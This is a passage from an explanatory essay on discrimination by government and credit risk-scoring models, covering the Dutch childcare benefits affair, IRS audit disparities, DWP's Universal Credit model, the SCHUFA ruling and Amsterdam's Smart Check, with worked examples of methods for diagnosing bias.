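Without the nationality input, foreign citizens would have received lower scores and fewer checks. But the office would still have checked the applications at the top of the list. If, for example, 40 of the top 100 applicants in a month were foreign citizens, and removing the input reduced that to 25, 15 Dutch citizens would have taken their places. The change would have made the selection fairer, but any of those 15 who had made a small mistake would have faced the same repayment rule.

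Nobody has published figures like these for the real model. On the May 2018 scorecard, the scores for the two possible answers to the nationality question differed by nine points. How often those points moved someone into the top 100 depended on all the other inputs, so the difference does not show how many extra checks foreign citizens faced.

Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. In January 2014, after a fraud tip, they retrieved data on every Ghanaian citizen who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. Their own analysis found no link between nationality and misuse. DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. The childcare model cannot explain that figure because it did not use second nationalities.

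It is less clear whether ethnic prejudice lay behind the input. Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling and argues that choosing this input reveals an assumption that people of certain nationalities are more likely to commit fraud. The data protection authority found too little evidence of racial discrimination. The cabinet said in a document published by the Tweede Kamer that institutional bias can lead to racism but does not have to.

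Amnesty's conclusion about what the designers believed goes beyond what the documents show. A model can give weight to nationality because of a pattern in past cases. This one treated Belgians the same as Ghanaians and counted people with both Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch, so the input was a crude proxy for ethnicity. Still, someone had to give the model nationality data, and the benefits office could not show why it was necessary.

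### What if the model had not learned from past findings?

The benefits office kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications to the model's training data. If the model had flagged those applications, this was a feedback loop, but the published evidence does not show how the office selected them.

In February 2014 the tax authority's fraud managers also decided to add CAF files to the information used for selecting risks. This could have caused serious bias. According to a project proposal at the social affairs ministry, most childminding agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets. A model trained on CAF files could therefore have learned whom officials suspected rather than who made more mistakes. The Tweede Kamer inquiry does not establish whether the files were used to train this model.

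Retraining removed nationality from the model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict which applications were incorrect. This is the only documented effect of retraining on that input. The tax authority said that better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of mistakes. One would expect a runaway feedback loop to make nationality look more predictive. But other inputs could have taken over some of nationality's role, so its removal does not rule out a loop. The office also kept no documentation of training before March 2016, so nobody can check how the weight given to nationality changed in the first years.

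If the tax authority is right that the model had used nationality since 2013, discrimination was present from the start and did not depend on a feedback loop. A model that never learned from new cases might even have kept using nationality for longer.

### What if the office had not had to earn back its costs?

The savings target is better documented than the feedback loop. From the 2013 plan onwards, the benefits office received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to earn it back by reducing erroneous payments. Blankestijn, its director at the time, testified that ministries wanted their money back through applications that the office did not pay.

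In late 2018 the office moved staff from handling objections to carrying out extra checks to meet the target. As a result, on her second working day that December, Blankestijn's successor had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks. The parents concerned had to wait longer to have any mistakes corrected.

Amnesty International describes a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. The inquiry's evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, because witnesses described a target for benefits not paid rather than for money collected from parents.

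The target, combined with the all-or-nothing rule, still rewarded harsh decisions. Withholding the whole benefit from the low-income family in the example saves €14,400, while a proportional correction saves €288. The office could save €25 million by withholding the whole benefit in about 1,700 such cases, but would need about 87,000 proportional corrections to save the same amount.

Without the target, the office would probably have employed fewer people to check claims and had less reason to neglect objections. But many parents would still have faced ruinous debts, because officials adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009 and were already stopping benefits for whole groups before the target existed. Former state secretary Weekers argued that such a plan is harmless if managers do not treat the expected savings as a target, but the inquiry found that the benefits office treated them as one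 until 2019.

### How many people did the model harm?

A rough calculation suggests that most of the accusations did not begin with the model. If employees checked only 100 applications a month, they checked about 3,100 in the 31 months for which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirmed the use of nationality. Counting from January 2013 gives at most 6,900. Some of these applications were presumably correct, and many must have come from Dutch citizens. By comparison, officials accused at least 25,000 people of intent or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019.

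The number of checks may have been higher, because the benefits office also said it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8. But CAF had its own sources, such as tips from the police and health inspectors. The tax authority said CAF sometimes looked at the model's scores for extra information but did not use them to choose its cases. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to the discriminatory practices it describes.

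Proportional repayment would probably have helped more parents than any other change considered here. It would have limited their debts whether a check began with the model, a tip or an official's suspicion. As in Robodebt, a faulty rule caused most of the harm.

The number of victims is uncertain. In January 2021, the government published a decree providing for a quick flat-rate payment to affected parents, alongside its response to the inquiry (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'*, 2021). Eventually 44,000 people received compensation. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, citing seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

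The dispute concerns parents who qualified because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without first sending a letter. Many did receive one, according to records that the government's audit service confirmed as accurate earlier in 2026. Officials had warned about this from the beginning, but politicians and senior civil servants feared appearing to treat parents unfairly again. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, and said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

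If NRC's sources are right, at most 24,000 of those compensated were victims, and the government paid at least €600 million to people who did not qualify. The 44,000 payments are therefore a poor measure of the harm. They are an even poorer measure of discrimination, because they do not show whom the model flagged or whose nationality affected the result. NRC's report does not undermine the finding that the model discriminated, which is based on how the model treated applicants, not on how many people were later compensated.

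### Four meanings of intent

Whether the affair was discrimination "without intent" depends on what intent means. None of the investigations established that the tax authority had intent in the narrowest sense, which is wanting a group to suffer. However, some of its staff were openly hostile. CAF's weekly reports used the phrase "licence to disturb", and the fraud register's remarks about "non-Western appearance" also suggest hostility. The record is incomplete, because the inquiry's remit did not include nationality profiling and an employee had deleted the results of searches by nationality.

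Intent can also mean choosing a trait as a risk factor. The benefits office did this when it gave the model nationality as an input, and again when it searched for Ghanaian applicants. The people responsible may have expected only to find errors more efficiently, but the difference in treatment was deliberate. European law does not require a hostile motive for direct discrimination, and the data protection authority based its finding on discrimination bans in the Dutch constitution and human rights treaties that are broad enough to cover nationality.

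A third meaning of intent is knowing about the harm and carrying on. There is strong evidence of this for the repayment rule. Senior tax officials testified that the rule had given them "stomach aches". In late 2014 officials told Wiebes, then state secretary for finance, that it could cause parents serious financial problems. He supported a softer rule and offered to discuss it with the social affairs minister, but then forgot, and nobody reminded him. In March 2017 an internal legal adviser recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents, but the benefits office's managers did not follow the advice. A month after the Ombudsman's report, Wiebes told parliament that there was no sign of unnecessary harm, an answer he later called "idiotic".

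The evidence is weaker for the nationality input. In July 2017, the tax authority denied using nationality, but the input remained in the model for another 15 months. The people who answered either knew the denial was false or had not checked their own system properly.

The last and weakest sense of intent is failing to check. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority did not assess the risks to human rights before using the model. Nobody tested the assumption that 80% of parents in CAF cases were in the wrong. In early 2013 a note to the social affairs minister, Asscher, mentioned that parents often had to repay large sums. He testified that he regretted not asking more about it.

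### Can harm be unintended after a warning?

An organisation may not know at first that its rules are ruining honest people. If someone tells it and it can change the rules but does not, it has accepted the harm in exchange for something else, such as savings or avoiding a legal precedent. It can then no longer call the harm an accident, even if it still wishes the harm would not happen.

This argument fits much of the Dutch case. The inquiry's chair, Van Dam, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020) that ministers and top officials had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the damage. The inquiry's report lists ten, including the choice of the strict rule in 2009 and the rejection of the legal adviser's recommendation in 2017.

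A defender of the government could reply that an organisation does not know everything its employees know. Ministers complained of a "layer of clay" in the tax authority that stopped bad news from reaching them. In a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), one speaker objected that the inquiry had not found any one man responsible for everything and that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem.

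This reply may excuse a particular minister, but it is a weaker defence of the organisation, whose leaders are responsible for ensuring that warnings reach someone who can act. The Ombudsman had warned the government in a report that it was treating parents too harshly, not that its model discriminated by nationality. Ignoring that report made the government responsible for continuing the harsh treatment, but it does not show that the government knowingly discriminated.

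Another reply is that blame and causal explanation are separate questions. The model raised foreign citizens' scores whether or not the director knew. Preventing a similar case requires knowing that the harm did not depend on a hostile official, and that dismissing the people in charge would have left the input and the repayment rule in place. On this view, "without intent" describes how the harm can arise and does not excuse anyone.

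The distinction is useful, but the two questions overlap once managers have been warned. If they could have stopped the harm and decided not to, that decision is one of its causes. A full explanation of the debts that parents still faced in 2018 therefore includes the people who knew what the rule was doing and kept it, as well as the rule and the target.

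## Telling the causes apart

The size of a disparity does not show its cause, because prejudice, feedback and financial incentives can each produce the same gap and often act together. Researchers can learn more when they can change one part of a system and see whether the disparity changes. The records of the Dutch childcare affair are too incomplete to show how much of the discrimination came from each cause.

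Suppose a city's fraud records show errors in 16% of the claims it checked in group A and 10% in group B. Inspectors then check a random sample from each group and find errors in 12% of group A's claims and 10% of group B's. Four points of the original six-point gap therefore came from how the city had chosen whom to check. Other inspectors then judge the same random files without seeing names or anything else that reveals the group, and mark 10% as wrong in both. The remaining two points therefore came from the first inspectors' judgment. If the city had stopped after the random sample, it would have concluded that people in group A really made more mistakes.

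Each explanation for a disparity predicts a different result when someone tests it:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Judge old cases again without showing the group | The gap in recorded errors shrinks |
| Feedback loop | Compare the system's records with random samples over several years | The records misstate the gap, and the error depends on the system's earlier choices |
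| Misdirected objective | Retrain the model on the same cases with a different target | The model flags different groups |
| Poorer data on one group | Compare prediction errors, then add better information | Errors are larger for that group, and better information reduces them |
| A real difference | Judge a random sample without showing the group | The gap remains |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Judging files blind corrects bias in the judgment but not in the selection of files, and a file may still contain the suspicions of the official who compiled it. A mismatch with a random sample shows that the records are skewed, but anonymous tips could have skewed them without any feedback loop. To check for a loop, the city could train the model with and without the cases the system selected. Even a real difference may result from earlier decisions, as when high interest rates cause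 some borrowers to default.

Random samples also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between error rates of 10% and 12%, a city would need to check about 3,800 files in each group. If the rates were 10% and 15%, about 700 per group would be enough. The input-swap test that Lighthouse Reports ran on Rotterdam's model needs no new investigations, but it only measures how much a trait affects the model's output and doesn't show why.

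### Racial disparities in American tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, provides the best worked example because it audits some tax returns at random. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury.

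The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of all taxpayers are Black. One taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, his surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others are to live in his neighbourhood. Multiplying these three ratios gives 24, which turns the odds that he is Black from 12:88 into 288:88, or a probability of about 77%.

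The multiplication assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably untrue. But the results changed little when the researchers used neighbourhood alone.

They then used the probabilities to calculate audit rates in two ways. For example, one neighbourhood might be 80% Black with an audit rate of 2%, and another of equal size might be 20% Black with an audit rate of 1%.

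- The probabilistic method counts everyone in the first neighbourhood as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. It gives audit rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. This is too small if the IRS audits Black residents more often than their neighbours.
- The linear method draws a line through the two neighbourhoods and extends it to places where everyone or no one is Black. It gives rates of 2.33% and 0.67%, a gap of 1.67 points. This is too large if the IRS audits people in mostly Black neighbourhoods more often for some other reason, such as low incomes.

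If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues tested the conditions on about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voter files, which list self-reported race, and found that both held. Nationally, the audit rate was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others, making them 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited.

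Most of the gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to people with low or moderate earnings. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. But Black claimants were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. In the researchers' main calculation, this difference accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall gap, but estimates from other methods range from 32% to 83%.

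Officials' reactions to people's names are an unlikely explanation, because a program that did not use race chose about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, with no human review.

#### Changing the prediction target

To avoid selective labels, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had selected at random and examined almost line by line. Black EITC claimants tended to underreport somewhat more tax than other claimants. But the IRS audited Black claimants more often even when the researchers compared, in effect, people who had underreported similar amounts, so the difference in underreporting could not explain the gap in audit rates.

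The main audit program for EITC claimants looked for excess claims for refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. It did not look for unpaid tax in general. The researchers trained one model to predict excess credits and another to predict all underreported tax, using the random audits and the same kinds of inputs. They also ranked the returns by the true amounts, which no tax authority could know in advance. This let them separate the effect of what the models were trained to predict from the effect of prediction errors.

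The IRS actually audited 3.00% of Black EITC claimants and 1.04% of other claimants, as estimated by the probabilistic method. The table shows what would have happened if it had audited the same overall share of claimants but selected them differently.

| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting on selected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
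| True excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the target reversed the disparity because Black and non-Black claimants tended to make different errors. Auditors found that 26.6% of Black claimants had listed a child or other dependent who did not qualify, compared with 16.3% of others. One likely reason is that people generally cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The largest unpaid sums came from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit. Non-Black claimants were about twice as likely as Black claimants to be among the 10% who hid the most business income.

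This is strong evidence that the objective contributed to the disparity, but it was not the only cause. Selecting returns by the true amount of excess credits would have produced a gap of 1.08 points, while the actual gap was 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that prediction errors explain some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child qualifies, and the father's name was missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The IRS may therefore find it harder to confirm a Black father's correct claim. Among unmarried men who claimed dependents, the audit rate was more than four points higher for Black men than for others.

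Biased labels could have played a part too. The researchers treated the random audit results as the truth, and nobody rejudged the cases without knowing who the taxpayers were. In ordinary mail audits, people who do not reply usually lose the credit, even though they may be entitled to it, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. If the random audits had the same weakness, some of the recorded difference in errors would be false.

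#### Why the IRS looked for excess credits

The IRS could have collected more money by looking for all underreported tax, but its focus on credits kept the cost of each audit down. Auditing an EITC return cost about $23 on average, but $370 if the return included substantial business income. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, an average EITC audit takes five hours to close, far less time than auditing a very rich taxpayer.

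The high audit rate for EITC claimants also has a political cause. In a 1997 deal, the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement to preserve the credit's funding. The credit also has a high rate of improper payments, 32% in 2022 according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, which gives the IRS another reason to check it.

Switching targets would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93% and make the audits almost ten times as expensive. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained auditors might have to do fewer audits at first. The switch would also replace one set of unequal errors with another, because the new model would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants, a larger difference than true underreporting would justify.

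An organisation can also change its objective by predicting the size of an error instead of its probability. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* that predicting dollar amounts shifted audits towards people with high incomes. Among EITC claimants, however, Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the choice between predicting size and predicting probability explained the racial gap.

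The study led Democratic lawmakers and academics to press the IRS for changes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told senators that the agency's own initial work supported the finding. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce the number of postal audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits, and test changes to how it selected returns.

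Fewer audits would reduce the burden on Black claimants, but would not by themselves make the selection more equal. If the IRS halved every claimant's chance of an audit, the rate would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants. The gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

### The outcome test

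Most organisations do not check people at random, but they know what happened in the cases they flagged. The outcome test, which also goes back to Gary Becker, compares how often flagged members of each group turn out to have done something wrong. If an agency needs less evidence to investigate people in group A, it will investigate more weak cases in that group and should find wrongdoing less often.

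The test can point in the wrong direction when risk is distributed differently within the groups. Suppose an agency flags everyone whose risk is above 20%. In group A, this includes 100 people with a 25% risk and 100 with a 75% risk. In group B, it includes 180 people with a 25% risk and 20 with a 75% risk.

| | People flagged | Errors found | Share of checks that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
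| Group A, threshold of 20% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Group B, threshold of 20% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Group A, threshold lowered to 10% | 300 | 115 | 38% |

The agency applies the same threshold to both groups, but the outcome test suggests that it is biased against group B. Now suppose it lowers the threshold for group A alone and flags another 100 people there, each with a 15% risk. It is now treating group A more harshly, but its checks still find errors more often in group A than in group B, so the test still wrongly suggests bias against group B.

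An agency's standard is visible only in the cases closest to its threshold, but its average success rate also includes many cases far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The Dutch student grants agency DUO found misuse more often when it visited students with a non-European background, but because of this problem, its success rate cannot show whether it held them to the same standard as others. Blattner and Nelson avoided the problem in their mortgage research by estimating default rates among people who had only just qualified.

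Researchers can also estimate the thresholds themselves. Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel did this in 2017 with 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They used the search rates and success rates of different police departments to estimate how suspicious officers had to be before they searched someone, and found that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than White drivers. The method needs assumptions about how risk is distributed, because nobody can observe each driver's true risk.

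Even a perfect comparison of borderline cases would miss some kinds of discrimination. If the investigators who decide whether a claim is wrong are prejudiced, the outcomes they record will be biased too. An organisation can also apply the same threshold to everyone while predicting the wrong thing. The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied looked fair when they compared patients' later costs, but unfair when they compared how ill the patients were.

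### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

Courts sometimes assign cases to judges almost at random, for example by who is on duty. Each judge then receives a similar mix of defendants, so researchers can use lenient judges' records to fill the gaps that selective labels leave in stricter judges' records.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach to compare an algorithm with New York City judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 fail to return. Now suppose the algorithm selects the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to be jailed. If six of those ten had failed to return, only 12 failures remain among the other 80, three fewer than the stricter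 judge had with the same number of releases. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from simulations that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Their method works only by making a lenient judge stricter, so it cannot cover people whom every judge had jailed.

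In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used a similar comparison to measure discrimination in the same city's courts. They wanted to compare release rates for Black and White defendants who would have behaved alike if released. They first had to estimate how many people in each group would have missed court or been arrested again if judges had released everyone.

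Suppose that, among Black defendants, judges who release 60% see misconduct by 15% of those they release, while judges who release 80% see misconduct by 18%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives 21%. So out of 100 defendants, a judge who releases 80 has released about 14 of the 21 who would commit misconduct and 66 of the 79 who would not. The researchers can make the same calculation for White defendants, then compare Black and White release rates among those who would commit misconduct and among those who would not.

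"Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions" found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. It found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. The estimate depends on how one extrapolates from the defendants who were released to what would happen if everyone were released, so it is most reliable where some judges release nearly everyone. It also counts new arrests as misconduct, and arrests depend partly on whom the police watch.

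In separate work, the same three economists found that a model trained without data on race would still recommend releasing White defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An algorithm can therefore make fewer mistakes than judges and still treat groups unequally.

A benefits office could create the same kind of evidence by assigning borderline files to its staff at random. It would then know whether an outcome reflected the claimant or a strict caseworker, as long as staff did not swap cases.

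### What Britain has disclosed about Universal Credit

These methods require data that outsiders rarely have. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. Staff then review each flagged request.

In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported on an internal DWP fairness analysis that campaigners had obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis, from February that year, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the DWP had blacked out which groups the model flagged too often. The department had not analysed race, sex or religion. It argued that there was no immediate concern about discrimination because a person always made the final decision.

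Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials also accepted at a hearing with MPs that the department's fraud-detection AI was biased, and said it was at an early stage of learning. After a parliamentary committee criticised the effect on claimants, the department insisted there was "nothing to worry" about, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

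In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals had proved correct, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of these figures. The department said that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. It could still be using a model that sends requests to staff for review, and such a model can burden one group more than another.

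The same reply gave a commitment to save £14.6 billion through work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. The advances model contributes very little to such savings. In a letter to MPs, the DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review. That is at most about £700 per request. The department added that better controls in general had prevented much more fraud.

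Reviews of existing Universal Credit claims matter more to the target. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that these reviews initially delivered about £7 for every £1 spent. He later corrected this, saying the department had initially expected that return.

The savings target gives the department a financial reason to check more claims, but it does not show that money caused the disparities in the advances model. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the model to predict a different outcome and see whether it flagged different people. They would also need to know how many flagged requests in each group were genuine, and to have staff reassess some of the rejected ones without knowing that the model had flagged them.

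Random checks would be just as important. The DWP's estimate of fraud in advances for 2024–25 ranges from nothing to £60 million. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the department has no formal programme of random checks on advances. The department does check random samples of Universal Credit claims to estimate fraud and error nationally. Linking those results to claimants' characteristics could show whether some groups really make more errors, though many claimants do not answer the optional questions about ethnicity and other traits.

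### How much a credit bureau must explain

Individuals can sometimes use data protection law to find out how a system assessed them. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four cases against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to pay by comparing them with groups who had similar records in the past.

Schebitz (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that SCHUFA had already sent the claimants their stored data and the scores it had passed to companies during the previous year, with a risk rating for each type of data. These types included past defaults and length of credit history, but also general details such as age, gender and number of addresses. The claimants also wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the scores.

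A court in Dresden had largely sided with the claimants. The Federal Court set aside the parts of those judgments that went against SCHUFA, and Dresden must hear all four cases again (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, the Federal Court's written reasons still require SCHUFA to explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. The bureau cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret (Rijo, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, 2026).

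The condition matters because SCHUFA only supplies the score, while a bank or landlord makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. But a rejected customer could hardly prove what happened inside a bank. Under the German court's ruling, courts will presume that the score was the reason if a company refuses a contract shortly after receiving it from SCHUFA, according to Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts").

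Hubrig objects that people still have to suffer a concrete disadvantage before they can demand a fuller explanation, so they cannot use this right to find a problem in advance. The court also doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The dispute concerned information from 2023, and SCHUFA has been introducing a new score with twelve published criteria since spring 2026. A new German law on scoring also took effect in November, but Hubrig argues the ruling will still matter because it interprets the general European right to an explanation.

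Such an explanation can help someone correct an error or spot a suspicious input. A woman who learns that her address lowered her score could ask whether it acts as a proxy for ethnicity. But she cannot learn from her own file whether people in her area really default more often, or whether lenders charged them more and so made default more likely. She would need the scores and repayment records of many people to find that out.

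Volunteers can pool their files, as more than 2,000 people did in 2018 for OpenSCHUFA, a campaign to examine the credit bureau SCHUFA's scores. Volunteers may not be representative, however, because people with the worst experiences may be keener to take part. A random sample of SCHUFA's records could avoid that problem, but a right to an explanation of one's own score does not give anyone access to one.

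## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model, and the case for stopping

Amsterdam has disclosed far more about its welfare model, Smart Check, than Britain has about Universal Credit. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, after other Dutch systems caused scandals. It left out sensitive traits, consulted welfare recipients, tested for bias and tried to correct what it found. In a live trial in 2023 the model still treated groups unequally, and the city abandoned it. Campaigners and researchers now disagree about whether the failure is a reason to stop making such predictions altogether.

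### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of their applications, and save €2.4 million a year.

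The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

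Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that learns a separate effect for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, then adds the effects together. This let officials see how much an applicant's assets had raised or lowered the score, but not whether the past decisions the model had learned from were right.

Like Rotterdam, Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, using 3,400 of them. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the label was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

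The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and the city set the threshold for flagging at 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

### The first test

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm applicants, so no group should bear more than its share of them. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

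The table shows the original model's results by nationality.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the opposite, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. By the city's chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

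These rates imply that the people who judged the cases found about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones "investigation worthy". Both figures are so far above 7% that the test cases cannot have been typical applications.

They also show a weakness in the city's measure, which a model could meet while flagging honest applicants in one group more often than in the other. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard. But only 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so an honest non-Dutch applicant would have had a 37% chance of being flagged and an honest Dutch applicant a 28% chance.

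### Reweighting the data

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted during training. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. A standard formula would use these weights:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
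| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

The model now learns from data in which both groups appear equally likely to need investigating. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. Reweighting doesn't change any labels, so a case that an investigator misjudged keeps its wrong label and only counts for more or less. If the groups really did differ, the weighting also hides that difference.

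Reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The original model had also wrongly flagged parents more often than people without children, a gap that the city had not examined and that reweighting widened.

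Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about such problems. For example, he pointed out that correcting the figures for migrants as a whole would not protect migrant women. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 of 100 Dutch men and 20 of 100 migrant women, but no Dutch women or migrant men. Men and women are wrongly flagged at the same rate, and so are Dutch people and migrants, even though everyone wrongly flagged is a Dutch man or a migrant woman. An auditor can check such combinations, but each extra trait leaves fewer people in each group and makes the results less reliable.

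### The 2023 pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking out applications that deserved investigation.

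Investigations probably increased because the model had learned from cases in which more than half of the people were labelled worth investigating, a much higher share than among real applicants. If the true shares were 50% in the training data and 7% among real applicants, a score of 0.56 would mean odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Adjusting for the lower base rate multiplies those odds by 7/93, which gives a real probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of needing an investigation, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

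The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city had chosen its weights to fit past cases, and the correction may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce a relative gap that large only about 3.5% of the time.

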